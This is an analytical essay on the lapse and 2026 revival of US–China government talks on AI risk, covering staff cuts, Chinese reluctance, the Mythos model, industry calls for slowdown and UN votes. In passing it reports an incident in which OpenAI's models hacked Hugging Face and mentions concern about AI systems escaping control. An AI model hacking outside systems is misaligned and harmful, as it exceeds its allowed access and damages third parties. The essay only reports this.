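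The department replied that many of the offices it was closing duplicated others or had outlived their purpose. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in the envoy's office, also saw some duplication, but told FedScoop that the White House could not carry out its AI policy without operational staff. The cuts were not aimed at AI talks with China; the department also fired its top experts on the South China Sea that month, as Michigan Public's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025) reported.

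Before the staff cuts, the second round of the dialogue was already overdue and, according to Sullivan, Trump's team had shown little interest in it during the transition. The cuts therefore don't appear to have ended the dialogue. Trump and Xi later agreed to a new one under the Treasury without waiting for the White House to rebuild the NSC. Curlee wrote in July 2026, after that agreement, that regular coordination below cabinet level had never resumed. The cuts do help explain why nobody inside the government pushed for a revival in 2025, and why the talks came back in a different department.

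### Beijing's share of the delay

The dialogue had stalled before Trump took office, partly because of the dispute over chip controls, so his policies cannot fully explain why the understandings were dropped. Geopolitechs inferred from the make-up of China's delegation that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US–China relations and AI safety as secondary.

China also had a deeper reason for reluctance. The article *MAD problem* cites Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically stronger country. They remember the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and worry that a deal would lock China into second place. Some Chinese commentators also fear that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets.

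Fudan University puts more of the blame on Washington. It says the "scheduled" second round never reached the agenda after Trump's inauguration. But neither government had announced a date for it, so "scheduled" is too strong. The dispute over chips explains the 2024 delay better than anything Trump did.

That explanation fits 2025 poorly, since Xi was willing to name AI as a subject for cooperation that year. Chinese experts soon went further. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China. The next month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was making an offer for the government, but both spoke before Washington had shown any public interest.

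Even then, Beijing was slow to act. Shortly before the May summit, Washington was waiting for China to name an official to lead its side, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. Bessent said at the summit that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen weeks to start. In July a source quoted by Quartz said China would need another month of internal consultations to decide which ministries should send people.

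Quartz reported, however, that the Chinese side now preferred technical discussions to political ones. This was almost the reverse of what American officials had complained about in the Geneva talks.

### No deadline, and someone else's name

The Geneva AI dialogue could end without anyone taking action. The American Institute of Physics described a similar problem with US science agreements in 2025, when the State Department was planning to close the office that looked after them. Some of those agreements renew automatically, while others lapse unless officials act. The AI dialogue was more fragile than either kind because it had no expiry date to force a decision. The US–China trade truce had an expiry date, which is partly why trade negotiators kept meeting.

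Arrangements with a weak form can last. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have no official status but have continued since 2019, which Brookings attributes to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Stronger arrangements can also fail. Kimmel recalls that during the Chinese spy balloon incident in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis telephone link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The form of the Geneva dialogue meant that it could be abandoned without penalty, but this does not explain why someone thought it wasn't worth keeping.

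Trump may have preferred a deal he could claim as his own, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The White House used Trump's term for AI in naming the new dialogue and did not mention the Biden-era dialogue. However, no official is known to have said that the administration dropped the old dialogue because it was Biden's. Trump also kept some of what he inherited, including the rule that a human must be involved in nuclear decisions.

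The timing is the bigger problem for the idea that Trump mainly wanted an AI deal of his own, because he could have announced one in Busan in October 2025, when Xi raised the subject. Wanting his own deal probably explains the new name better than it explains the fifteen-month gap.

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented abilities to carry out cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model raised concern about AI at high levels of the US and Chinese governments. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

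Bessent quickly warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, and told the banks to prepare. Before the May summit he described the previous month in AI as "a step change in the power of one large language model", almost certainly referring to Mythos. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* says a newspaper profile in late April revealed that the administration had a standing effort to monitor AI risks, from misuse to systems that escape control. The Decoder reported that by early May Bessent was leading discussions about formal talks, with the Chinese vice finance minister Liao Min as his counterpart.

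The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue about a month after Mythos was released. The model plausibly led to the agreement, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. In 2024 American officials had asked China to discuss dangers that Chinese officials considered theoretical, but in 2026 the Americans could point to an existing model that criminals could use against either country.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a well-established Chinese foreign policy think tank, also cited Mythos in an essay published on the first day of Trump's visit. It argued that losing control of AI could cause crises, including nuclear, biological and financial ones, and that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead a response. China was also doing more work on AI safety by then. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks,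 and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's.

The same two presidents met at the Busan and Beijing summits. Relations were already improving in Busan, where they settled a trade deal, but AI came up only as an item on Xi's list. Seven months later in Beijing, after Mythos, they agreed to a dialogue on AI. Mythos may not fully explain the change, because both governments also want results to announce from a state visit. Kimmel suggests that either government might want AI talks partly to add something to an otherwise difficult summit. Bessent presented AI as one of the three most important achievements of the Beijing trip, alongside trade and investment.

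Mythos also made some people in China more suspicious. *MAD problem* describes a fear there that American labs use talk of safety to control how the technology develops. The model gave both governments a reason to talk, but it also reminded Beijing that the United States was ahead.

### The companies' calls for restraint came later

The AI industry's loudest calls for restraint came in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was also slowing down. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month in protest over safety, and that another said publicly there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. On 23 September Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council about shared rules, and Amodei proposed a global alert system for AI incidents.

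Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, so these appeals cannot explain that decision. They don't fully explain the incident channel either, because Bessent had proposed it to Chinese negotiators in Manhattan three days before Amodei spoke at the UN, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies may have influenced him earlier and in private. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, say the private sector trusted Bessent and that he had helped repair relations between Anthropic and the administration.

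Actual incidents over the summer may have been more persuasive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident makes it easier to see why two governments would want to be able to warn each other.

Both governments rejected the companies' main request, to slow down. The Trump administration refused because of the race with China. The Chinese foreign ministry also pushed back, warning against "fear-mongering". Some advocates of slowing down were waiting for the governments to lead. The Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that important groups might not take a slowdown seriously until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least possible.

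The wider political pressure was mixed. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump and Xi to agree on an AI treaty. In May, Semafor found that James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported talks with China, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and feared it would use the talks to steal intellectual property. Two senators are too small a sample to generalize from, but Trump was hearing at least some support from his own side.

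### Why the Treasury could restart the talks

Bessent was an unlikely person to bring back a Biden-era idea. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he told the Wall Street Journal in April 2026. The next month he argued that the United States could talk to China because it was ahead. According to Fudan University, he also said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. This argument let the administration present talks as a benefit of dominance and hold them without changing its policy.

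Bessent also had a working relationship with the Chinese side. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were the administration's "point guys on China". They already met Vice-Premier He Lifeng regularly, so they didn't need a new delegation or the interagency meetings that the White House had stopped holding. The threat to banks also gave the Treasury more reason to be interested in AI than a finance ministry would usually have.

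Putting AI into the trade talks may also have helped with the old argument over chips. Stanciuc reports that the two sides kept export controls out of their AI discussion in September 2026. Unlike the Chinese delegation in Geneva, He Lifeng had other opportunities to raise them. Kimmel similarly argues that export controls should stay in the economic channels where officials already discuss them.

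China may also have come to need American chips a little less urgently. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. When Washington approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing was wary of the conditions, which included a share of the revenue for the US government and testing in the United States. Still, looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so the dispute continued in a different part of the agenda.

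The friendlier relationship between Trump and Xi made all this easier. A crisis can end such talks suddenly, as happened to several US–China dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The several summits planned for 2026 gave officials on both sides dates to work towards and a reason to avoid a crisis. But good relations were not enough by themselves in Busan, and they don't explain why the presidents chose to add AI.

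### What worried Trump and what China wanted

Trump agreed to the dialogue but never seemed very comfortable with guardrails, which he feared could cause the United States to lose its lead. On the morning of the September summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He presumably meant that the Department of Justice could prosecute people who misused AI, and that the government didn't need new rules for the companies that make it.

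Trump also claimed in that post that China agreed with him. Roytburg contrasts this with Xi's call a few hours later for AI to stay under human control. Trump was partly right, because Beijing also opposed a slowdown. But Xi wanted the two governments to manage AI jointly rather than leave it as it is.

Some former US officials saw a more self-interested reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. A China hawk could accept that argument, but it would also give Chinese officials good reason to be careful about what they said in the talks.

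China's ambassador, Xie Feng, made the official case for talks before the May summit. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. The embassy's spokesperson also said China was ready to discuss reducing AI risks.

Chinese scholars were more specific. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is a good argument for an incident channel. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wanted exchanges on testing methods and safety incidents, but only if they were reciprocal. She thought China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone.

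Status probably mattered too. Fudan University read Bessent's phrase about "two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China was a peer. That reading was generous, since Bessent also called China "substantially behind" in the same period, but it shows what some people in China hoped to gain. Talks with Washington let Xi appear both responsible and equal, and required very little of him.

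### Yes to Beijing, no to the UN

In one week of September 2026, Bessent offered China an incident channel and Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy, but comparing the understandings suggests a more consistent pattern.

| Understanding or text | Cost to Washington | What China gave | Forum | Who handled it | What the Trump administration did |
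|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue, 2024 | Low, unless chips were included | A delegation | Bilateral | Officials below cabinet level | Let it lapse |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Almost none; US rules were already stricter | The same statement | Bilateral | Presidents | Kept the content, did not cite the statement |
| AI resolutions, 2024 | Support for UN goals and a UN role | Co-sponsorship | UN | UN diplomats | Rejected the goals |
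| Texts on military and nuclear AI, 2025 | More UN discussion and scrutiny | A yes vote on one, an abstention on the other | UN | UN diplomats | Voted no |
| 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel | Some information about US models and incidents | The same, in principle | Bilateral | Treasury secretary and vice-premier | Proposed the channel |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Little, as Bessent described it | The same promise, according to Bessent | Bilateral | Presidents | Announced it |

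The burden of each commitment does little to explain which ones Washington accepted. All of them were light, and Washington voted against the UN text on military AI but proposed an incident channel, although a working channel could prove more burdensome than the text.

The rank of the officials involved explains more. The officials who led the Geneva dialogue soon left the government, while a cabinet member with direct access to Trump leads the 2026 dialogue. But the Lima statement got no follow-up, even though two presidents had made it.

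Reciprocity and the choice of forum are the better explanations, and they are hard to separate. In talks with Beijing, Washington can ask for something in return from the only country it regards as a serious rival in AI, help set the agenda, and leave when it likes. In the General Assembly, it has one vote among 193 and no veto, and other countries can bring the subject back every year. The United States also gets nothing specific from China by making a promise there. China voted for one of the 2025 texts and abstained on the other without taking on any obligation to the United States.

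The administration seems to object to rules it doesn't control, rather than to multilateral meetings in general. Curi and Caputo mention two events it organised. In June 2026 Trump and Bessent appeared with AI executives at a G7 press conference about an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, led talks on AI at a G20 meeting in North Carolina.

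This preference for talks that the United States can lead or leave explains the UN votes and the shape of the 2026 dialogue, but not its timing. Bilateral talks were just as easy to lead or leave in 2025, but nobody in Washington started any. The talks began only once there was a threat that the Treasury considered its own problem and a series of summits at which Bessent could raise it.

If that is right, the new arrangement could be easy to lose even though senior officials lead it. Bessent's successor at the Treasury might not see AI models that can hack as a reason to talk to China.
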